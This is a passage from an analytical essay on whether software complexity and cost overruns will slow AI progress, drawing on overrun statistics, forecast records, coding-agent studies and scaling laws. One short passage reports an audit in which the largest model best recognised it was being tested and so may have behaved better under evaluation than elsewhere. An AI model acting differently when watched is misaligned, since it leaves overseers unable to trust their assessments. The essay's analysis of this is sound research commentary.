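To turn this into a share of all projects, we need to know how many at least doubled their budgets. The paper reports that 495 projects, or 26.5% of the observations, are in the tail, but 495 is only 10.6% of 4,677. The 26.5% would fit a total of about 1,870, which is a plausible number for the projects that went over budget at all, although the paper does not say so. The reported mean ratio of 1.8 also fits 10.6% better. Under the fitted law, projects in the tail have an average ratio of about 8.7, so if they made up 26.5% of all projects, the overall mean would be at least 2.3. If they made up 10.6% and the others averaged about 1, the overall mean would be about 1.8.

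| Actual cost exceeds the estimate by a factor of | Share of projects that at least doubled | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 41% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.07% |

Someone told that a system will cost $10 million could therefore keep that figure as the middle of the forecast, but should allow about one chance in ten that it will cost more than $20 million and one in 80 that it will cost more than $100 million. The law also implies that a project that has already cost twice its budget has a 41% chance of doubling in cost again, and that the chance stays at 41% after each further doubling. With a bell curve, that chance would quickly shrink to almost nothing.

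The 12% figure is approximate. Refitting the law to resampled data changed the exponent by about 0.2 either way, which puts the chance between roughly 8% and 16%. More projects also exceeded a ratio of 10 than the fitted law predicts.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' further claim that the average overrun of IT projects does not exist seems too strong. A power law has no finite mean when its exponent is 2 or less, and they do get exponents below 2 when they fit only the projects above certain ratios, from about 7 to 19. But the power law they fit to the whole tail has a finite mean, and a company can lose only a finite amount of money. That fit does imply an infinite variance, so one new disastrous project can shift the average of even a large sample.

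Time matters more than money for AI forecasts, and delays were less extreme than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 projects, and the fitted exponent was 3.3 for durations, compared with 2.3 for costs. The fitted law implies that about 2.5% of the projects that took at least twice as long as planned took more than ten times as long as planned. The equivalent figure for costs is 12%.

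### One faulty component

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from dependencies between the parts of a system. Suppose the tariff table in the parcel program turns out to need a redesign. The billing, customs form and refund programs all read the table, so they may need changes too, and so may anything that depends on them. A fault in a part that nothing else uses would affect only that part. The researchers compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends less on the lightning than on how many trees stand close together.

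They tested the idea with a simulation.

1. Each simulated project had 300 components that should cost one unit apiece, so the whole project should cost 300.
2. About half the components had no dependencies. Another 150 had links to between one and five others, one had links to 25, and one had links to 75.
3. The computer picked one component at random and gave it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount equally likely.
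4. Every component linked to it then overran by the same amount, and so did the components linked to those, until the chain ran out.

If the overrun is X and it reaches k components, the project's ratio is

1 + kX / 300

A fault that stays in one component can raise the project's cost to at most 1.9 times the original (580/300). If the fault spreads so that ten components each overrun by 140 units, the ratio is 5.7. After 5,000 runs, the largest ratios followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

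The match is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated power law begins at a ratio of 28.7, while the real one begins at 2. By the fitted law, only about 3% of the real projects that at least doubled their budgets went beyond 28.7, so the simulation reproduces the pattern in a range that contains very few of the projects it should explain. The simulation also assumes the extreme overruns that most need explaining. It allows a single component to cost up to 281 times its estimate, a limit taken from the worst overrun of any whole project in the data, but doesn't explain why a component would overrun that much.

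The fat tail in software costs has other possible causes. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, compared a large set of expert forecasts with what happened and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed. If experts' forecasts generally behave like this, the tail in software costs may come as much from how people estimate as from how software fits together. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also split their projects into thirds by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the tails. If cascades were the main cause, one might expect larger systems to have fatter tails, because they have more parts that can be affected. However, cost is only a rough proxy for complexity, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects.

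The idea is still believable because it describes something programmers often see. It would also explain why managers are surprised, since the most dangerous component may look unremarkable until someone has to change it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend identifying the components that many others depend on and giving them extra resources from the start.

### Why overruns say little about the pace of progress

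An overrun measures how wrong an estimate was. Suppose two teams build the same system in the same time for $3 million, but one had estimated $1 million and the other $4 million. Their ratios of actual to estimated cost are 3 and 0.75, even though they were equally productive. If better tools halved both the estimated and the actual cost of every project, these ratios would not change. The steady overruns between 2002 and 2014 are therefore compatible with fast progress, slow progress or none.

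Overruns also don't support the progress argument's second premise, that each further piece of work takes more effort as software grows. If estimators know that large programs take more effort per line, they will allow for it and the ratio will stay near 1. Conversely, a field with a low effort exponent could still have poor estimates.

Overruns could slow AI more indirectly, if developers ran out of money or had to abandon systems that others were waiting for. How much this matters depends on whether the next advance needs just one of several projects to succeed or all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose that each project independently has a 10% chance of a ruinous overrun, close to the share that spent at least twice their budgets.

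If each project has an independent 10% chance of a ruinous overrun, the chance that three rival companies building the same kind of model all have one is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. One company may go bankrupt, but users will hardly notice a delay. If instead one company needs five new systems to work before it can start a training run, the chance that at least one has a ruinous overrun is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

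AI research as a field is mostly in the first position, and each developer is partly in the second. Real companies are not independent. They buy similar chips and copy one another's methods, so an idea that disappoints one will probably disappoint the others at about the same time. The chance of a shared delay is therefore well above one in a thousand, but it should still be lower than a particular company's chance of being late.

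### AI forecasts that expected too little

Recent AI forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

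| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
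| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. Todd blames them partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of the early forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in predictions from mid-January 2026, one of which already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

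Some forecasts were accurate. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the median forecasts for 2025 as mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, but the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting several, and the very large misses in Todd's list tend to be on questions with longer horizons or sudden jumps.

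The scores in the table are also not independent, because a single surge in the ability of AI models would raise results in mathematics, programming and revenue together. Beating five forecasts is therefore less informative than it seems. Earlier forecasts did not all err in the same direction. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that people had repeatedly over-hyped AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of AI experts with actual progress about six years later and concluded that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right". Predicting faster progress across the board because the last 18 months were fast could be as wrong as predicting slower progress because software is usually late.

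### Which record to use

Todd found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, was mostly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, not a measured distribution, Todd says that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Overruns of this size are familiar in software projects, and the similarity makes sense because the leaders were largely talking about their own companies' plans. Even AI 2027, which explicitly allowed for large codebases, was a little too fast. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace.

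Overrun data are therefore the better guide when an organisation promises a specific system by a specific date. The forecaster can start from the organisation's estimate and allow for a long tail of bad outcomes.

Todd's record is a closer comparison for forecasts of when AI will first be able to do something. A benchmark record is the best score by any system, so projects that failed or finished late do not lower it. Outsiders make most of these forecasts, and they have no plan of their own to be optimistic about. Todd's record is short, though, and the comparison depends on the trend since 2024 continuing.

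Transformative AI involves questions of both kinds. Suppose a model can do most of the work of an insurance company's claims department. Before it changes that company, somebody has to connect it to the payment system, the customer records and thirty years of scanned letters. This is an ordinary IT project, and thousands of other companies would each need one. Some would overrun disastrously, as the power law predicts, but the median project would cost about as much as budgeted, and the more successful companies could take customers from the rest. The record of overruns gives some support to the delays that Kapoor and colleagues expect between a new capability and its effects on society, but not to a slowdown in the capabilities themselves.

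Assurance work within a developer also resembles a single project more than a race. A rival's work can't make up for a late safety case, because the case has to describe this developer's system, and it is incomplete until every claim it relies on has evidence. If one test turns out to be invalid, the claims that rest on it need new work, much as in a cascade. No study has measured how far such work overruns. But if it behaves like other projects with many dependent parts, a developer that sets its release date first and fits the assurance into the remaining time will sometimes need far more time than it has.

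## Do AI coding agents lower the cost of complexity or add to it?

The effort and overrun figures given so far are for software that people wrote. AI coding agents could improve those figures by making each change easier, or worsen them by filling programs with code that is harder to change later. Studies of real projects suggest that agents speed up work and produce more code. They probably also leave programs more complex, but the added complexity looks too small to cancel the gain in speed. People's capacity to review code has not kept up with the increased output, which is a bigger problem for assurance than for progress.

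### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can read a whole project, edit several files and run commands. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured how open-source projects changed after their developers started using it. The study identified 806 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that contained a Cursor settings file, and treated the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. It compared them with 1,380 projects that never added such a file, matched on programming language, age and recent activity.

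The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in projects that didn't. For example, if the adopters' code became 50% more complex while the other projects' code became 6% more complex, the estimated effect would be 1.50 / 1.06, an increase of about 42%. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but their trends were similar in the months before adoption.

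He and colleagues measured complexity by scoring how hard code is to follow. They also counted warnings from static analysis tools, which look for suspicious code without running it.

In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code. This gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, projects added an average of 29% more lines but made hardly any more commits (saved sets of changes). Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

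Many of the new warnings were fairly minor. In a sample that He and colleagues examined, warnings about naming, tidiness and needlessly complicated code increased the most. Security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project each month, while warnings about misusing other software's functions fell.

Much of the added complexity came from projects getting bigger. In a second model with stronger controls for codebase growth, projects with Cursor were only 9% more complex than others growing in the same way. The 9% figure is the better measure of how AI-written code differs from what people would have written. But the people who maintain or assess a program have to deal with all of its complexity, so the 42% figure matters more to them.

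Even these increases are less certain than they look. He and colleagues calculated the difference-in-differences in three ways, and all three showed projects adding more lines. But the method that compares each month's adopters separately showed no significant change in warnings or complexity, with slightly negative estimates. That method is less likely to detect a real effect, because many months had fewer than 100 adopters, so it doesn't refute the main result.

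The study is also old for this field. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now, and the measurements ended in August 2025. Most projects were small, with a median of three contributors. A large company with dedicated testers might see less added complexity, or it might use the agents more heavily and see more.

### How much the added complexity slows later work

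The progress argument needs complexity to make later work slower, and He and colleagues estimated this effect too. Leaving out the other terms, their equation is

ln(lines added next month) = constant − 0.718 × ln(complexity)

If complexity doubles, the number of lines added is multiplied by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. He and colleagues report a fall of 64.5%, which equals 2^0.718 − 1, so they seem to have lost the minus sign. The equation predicts a rise of 64.5% if complexity halves. The same mistake appears to affect the 50.3% fall they report for a doubling of warnings, which should be about 33%.

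A fall of 39% is still large, but it corresponds to a doubling of complexity. The observed increase was 42%, which implies about 22% fewer lines (a multiplier of 1.42^−0.718). The 9% increase that remains after controlling for growth implies only 6% fewer.

The same model estimates that adopting Cursor raises lines added by 184% if everything else stays the same. Complexity would have to rise by 328% to cancel this, nearly eight times the observed increase. So complexity probably explains only a small part of why the speed gain disappeared. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. They can't test this, because the settings file stays in a project after people stop using the tool.

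Lines added are a crude measure of progress, since needlessly long code counts as faster work. Tangled code can also make a feature take more lines, and the measure would then understate how much complexity slows work.

### Agents that work more independently

With an editor such as Cursor, a programmer usually watches the agent work. Other agents work alone and submit a finished change for approval. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used almost the same method to study projects that began accepting such changes, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They separated 401 projects with no trace of earlier AI editor use from 117 that had already used one.

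| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Projects that were new to AI sped up and were still adding more lines six months later, so a gain in speed doesn't have to fade as it did with Cursor. Projects that already had an AI editor became more complex, with no gain in speed to offset it.

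Agarwal and colleagues read this as diminishing returns to AI tools. However, the projects in the second group were also much more popular and busier, so their maintainers may have taken longer to approve changes. This group had only 73 comparison projects. The complexity of its projects was also higher than expected two months before an agent made the first change, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

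Averaged across the two groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, close to the results for Cursor. The two studies share authors and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar results from an unrelated team would be.

### The problems that remain in the code

Extra warnings would matter little if developers soon dealt with them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits labelled as written or co-written by one of five AI assistants. They ran analysis tools on the code before and after each commit to find new problems, then checked whether each problem remained in the project's latest version.

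About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6% were mistakes that could make a program fail, and 5% were security risks. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

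Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the code. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers fix problems early or not at all. The other 77% includes problems that disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so developers deliberately fixed fewer than that.

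It is hard to say whether 22.7% is high, because the study has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues could not reliably identify commits that no AI had touched. They cite earlier research showing that code smells in human-written programs can also last a long time.

The AI commits studied removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. However, they introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed. AI assistants therefore seem to leave the number of code smells roughly unchanged while adding to the faults that would worry a safety assessor. Most of the code smells they remove follow simple patterns, whereas fixing a security problem often requires understanding how data moves through the program.

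Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to make the missing comparison. Despite its title, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* is a study plan from September 2026 and has no results yet. The researchers will give agents old bug reports and feature requests from established projects, along with the code as it stood at the time, and compare the agents' changes with those that developers made before 2021, when no AI agent could have helped. One difficulty is that the models may have seen the developers' solutions during training.

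### How much faster developers work

In a trial in early 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers on tasks they had listed from their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. It published the results that July and began a larger trial in August. In February, METR (2026) compared the new results with the earlier ones.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
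|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial suggests that AI slowed developers down, but the later results suggest that it sped them up. METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers did not submit some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest gains.

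The new developers' projects included smaller, newer and less mature codebases. If complexity were the main factor limiting agents, those developers might have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain is smaller. This is only weak evidence that complexity is not the main factor, because the intervals overlap and the groups differ in other ways.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI lets people quickly do things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have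 taken weeks but isn't very important to the project.

Value is the better measure for the progress argument because that argument is about how much useful work a developer gets for its resources. The survey may still overstate value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and participants in the early 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

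### Code that nobody has time to review

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap inside companies. Using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, they estimated that AI coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at coding, but increased finished software by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the same pattern, in which developers with AI write much more code but their releases of new software increase by less.

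This is what Brooks's limit predicts when a tool speeds up writing code but not checking it. A company can relieve the bottleneck by hiring reviewers, automating some of the reviewing, or reviewing less carefully. Reviewing less carefully is the cheapest option and can make a company look more productive for a while, but it removes one of the main reasons for trusting the code.

Anthropic's C compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions, is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues report that Claude made 3,957 commits to it, adding nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. According to the project's description, the compiler can build a working copy of the core of the Linux operating system. At 400 lines an hour, a speed chosen only for illustration, reading all the added lines would take about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks. The finished program may be much shorter, because the count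 includes lines that Claude later replaced.

The compiler is good evidence that agents can build a large program whose parts depend on one another. But compilers suit agents unusually well. The C language has a detailed written standard, and agents can test a new compiler on millions of existing programs. A company's billing system has nothing comparable, because many of its rules exist only in old contracts and in employees' memories. The compiler also doesn't show how expensive it would be for agents to keep changing a program that large for ten years.

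### Code that is too long to read but easy to check

Great length does not always prevent checking. If an agent writes a machine-checked proof that is 10 million lines long, a program can check it, even though one person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read it.

Nobody would have to read the whole proof. A computer would check the steps, so people would mainly have to confirm that the final statement was the intended one and that the proof relied on no illegitimate assumptions. Even very large work can therefore be checked if there is a short, exact statement of what it should achieve and a machine can check the rest.

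Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. If the agent later proved the same statement in 100,000 lines, then at least 99% of the original length was accidental, in Brooks's terms. The length of the first version would have made the problem look much harder than it was, and the same could be true of large AI-written programs.

Proofs are only partly comparable to ordinary software. Few programs have a specification as exact as a theorem, and a finished proof never needs a new feature. Complexity mostly does harm when someone has to change a program later, so a bloated proof is much less harmful than a bloated payment system. But if agents could shorten working programs as drastically as in this example, much of the technical debt they create would be temporary.

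### Is engineering still the bottleneck in AI research?

The argument that software complexity slows AI progress holds only if the cost of building software limits the speed of AI research, which may no longer be true. Kapoor and colleagues found fast progress on research tasks with easily verified results, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced on open-ended tasks.

If ideas and judgement are now the harder part, faster coding will help only up to a point. According to one reader's summary, a model by the METR researcher Kwa gives the same twofold ceiling as Brooks's formula if non-coding work takes half of researchers' time and all code needs its share of that work. On this model, a company whose code output has grown much more than twofold must also have sped up the other work or be producing less valuable code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

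Anthropic's overall pace is a broader test because it reflects ideas, experiments and engineering together. METR estimates that this pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, based on an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, which agents handle best.

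Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

A small experiment provides more direct evidence that better models speed up research engineering. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes this result more reliable than a survey, but the pilot used only one script, so it can't show whether the speedup would be as large in a codebase of a million lines.

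Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but gives AI less of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. Tadepalli points instead to the computing power used for research experiments, and uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

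Labour here includes people and AI. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress. The extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra computing power by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

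On both accounts, Anthropic's resources have grown faster than the difficulty of its work, including any difficulty added by more complex code. The disagreement matters more for predicting what might end the acceleration. If much of the acceleration comes from computing power for experiments, a chip shortage could slow Anthropic down even if its agents kept the code perfectly organized.

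## Do learned systems escape the patterns of written software?

A model's parameters follow some of the patterns of written software but not others. Larger models make fewer mistakes on average, whereas larger programs contain more faults. Recent gains in capability also seem to have needed little extra complexity in the core training code. But the effects of a change are harder to contain in a model than in a well-designed program, and nobody can yet read a model the way a programmer reads code.

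### Larger models make fewer mistakes on average

A language model learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Its score, called the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

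Scaling laws are formulas for how the average loss falls as developers train larger models on more data. One common version is

average loss = L + a / C^α

where C is the amount of computation in the training run, a and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and L is a floor. No model can get below the floor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 for the small models they trained. If α is 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, ten times as much computation removes 21% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times as much removes 37%.

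Written code has no such law. In the KOffice study, longer classes needed more fixes, and programmers don't remove faults by making a program longer. Each new line of code is another chance to make a mistake. A model's parameters aren't right or wrong individually, because training adjusts them all together to reduce the error, and a model with more of them can learn finer distinctions.

Larger models may also be easier to train to behave well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence.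 The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

### What the average leaves out

A low average loss puts only a weak limit on rare failures. Suppose a model's average loss is 2. Since losses are never negative, at most 10% of words can have a loss of 20 or more, because otherwise those words alone would push the average above 2. That limit is almost no help to an assessor who wants to rule out a failure that happens once in a million words.

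The average loss can improve while rare cases get worse. If a new model lowers the loss by 0.01 on ordinary words but raises it from 2 to 20 on one word in a million, those rare words add only 0.000018 to the average, so the developer will see a clear improvement. Loss also doesn't measure harm, so a wrong guess about the colour of a car can count as much as a wrong guess about the dose of a drug.

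Counting failed tasks instead of badly predicted words doesn't solve this. Suppose an update to the coding agent from earlier raises the share of tasks it completes from 90% to 95%, but also raises the rate at which it deletes a customer's data from one task in 10,000 to two. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks would show that the failure rate had halved, and would probably include no deletions.

Total failures also depend on how much people use a system. If a better model fails half as often but people give it four times as much work, failures double. Similarly, written software can have a low defect density but many faults in total.

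Butler and Finelli's calculation of how long a test has to run also applies to learned systems, because it does not depend on what is inside the program.

### Where the gains in capability come from

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, not just larger training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and the later stages of training all need it.

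Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of this progress. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here b represents the quality of the methods. The estimated value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore reduce ln(training computation) by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using roughly one-sixth as much computation (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9).

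The estimate depends heavily on k, and each family contained only four models. One family gives a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this is equivalent to multiplying computation by 30 each year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for slightly more than half of that growth. Its true share may be larger, since outsiders tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models required, according to the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish.

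An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author, who contributed to several of the existing estimates, now thinks nearly all of them were misleading. Much of the gain probably came from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by stronger models. Much of the rest may have come from a few innovations that help only at large scale.

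Gundlach and colleagues tested the second idea by comparing two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it around 2018. An LSTM reads text one word at a time, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once. In the results the essay quotes, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who adopted the Transformer and then only bought more chips would therefore have appeared to make steady algorithmic progress.

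Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data contributes 3.7. Together they give about 1,300, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else the study included. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, so the result extends a trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay gives a total of over 20,000 from the same line of research, which suggests how much such extrapolations can vary.

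The distinction matters less for a company that compares its methods every year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company triples its training computation, and its new methods are about three times as efficient as last year's at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. Only a small part of the measured gain depends on the extra computation.

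### Gains after the first stage of training

Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article. AECI is Anthropic's index of overall capability. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

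| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The three Claude models have the same loss but quite different capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

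Pretraining progress has since sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability indices have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Scaling laws are therefore a good guide to a model's average error in predicting text but a poor one to what the finished product can do.

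### Did the gains need more complicated code?

The largest gains seem to have needed little extra code. The better rule for dividing computation mostly changed the numbers developers chose, giving a smaller model and more data for the same budget. The Transformer was a new design, but its core fits in Karpathy's 200-line program. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes a 44-fold gain in efficiency in image recognition to a handful of techniques. One of these, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output, which takes about one line.

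Karpathy's nanochat, a compact program that trains a small chatbot, is a more recent example. It can train a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, roughly breaks down this 600-fold saving.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
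| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |

These factors are guesses by the essayist, who admits to having no experience training language models. If they are about right, most of the saving came from data and hardware, which add little to the complexity of the training program.

The same essay describes work that does add complexity. As developers buy faster chips and connect more of them, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers have to rewrite code to keep them busy. A company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, fall to 40% after an expansion, and need months of difficult engineering to return to 60%. Measures of algorithmic progress would show no gain from this work, but without it the expansion would have been partly wasted. The progress argument predicts this sort of rising effort, although here it comes from larger computer systems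 and not from the model's design.

Recent training methods also have more parts than those Gundlach and colleagues studied. A reply to the essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques used in recent open models, including a better way to adjust parameters that roughly doubles efficiency by itself. Such techniques can interfere with one another. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, efficiency rose 7.9 times, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A developer therefore can't rely on published gains to predict the combined effect, and has to test each new technique together with those already in use.

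Reinforcement learning reintroduces a good deal of written software. Each training environment needs a task, a place for the model to work and a program that grades the result, and Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. Their code can be independent, so the thousandth may be no harder to write than the tenth. But they all change the same model parameters, so their effects on the model are not separate.

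On balance, this evidence counts against the progress argument's first premise, that advances in AI need ever larger software. The core methods have stayed small, and much of the code that has grown is either made up of separate pieces or used to run more hardware.

### Changing one thing changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that learned systems lack the boundaries that let programmers change one part of a program at a time. They called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

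A small model for pricing parcels shows how this happens. Suppose the true cost of a delivery is 2 × weight + volume, and volume is usually about three times weight. A model trained only on weight will learn to charge about 5 for each unit of weight. If its developers add volume and retrain it, the charge for weight falls to about 2, although nobody meant to change it. The new prices are better on average, but any other program that relied on the old charge for weight will be wrong. Real models have billions of parameters that can shift this way.

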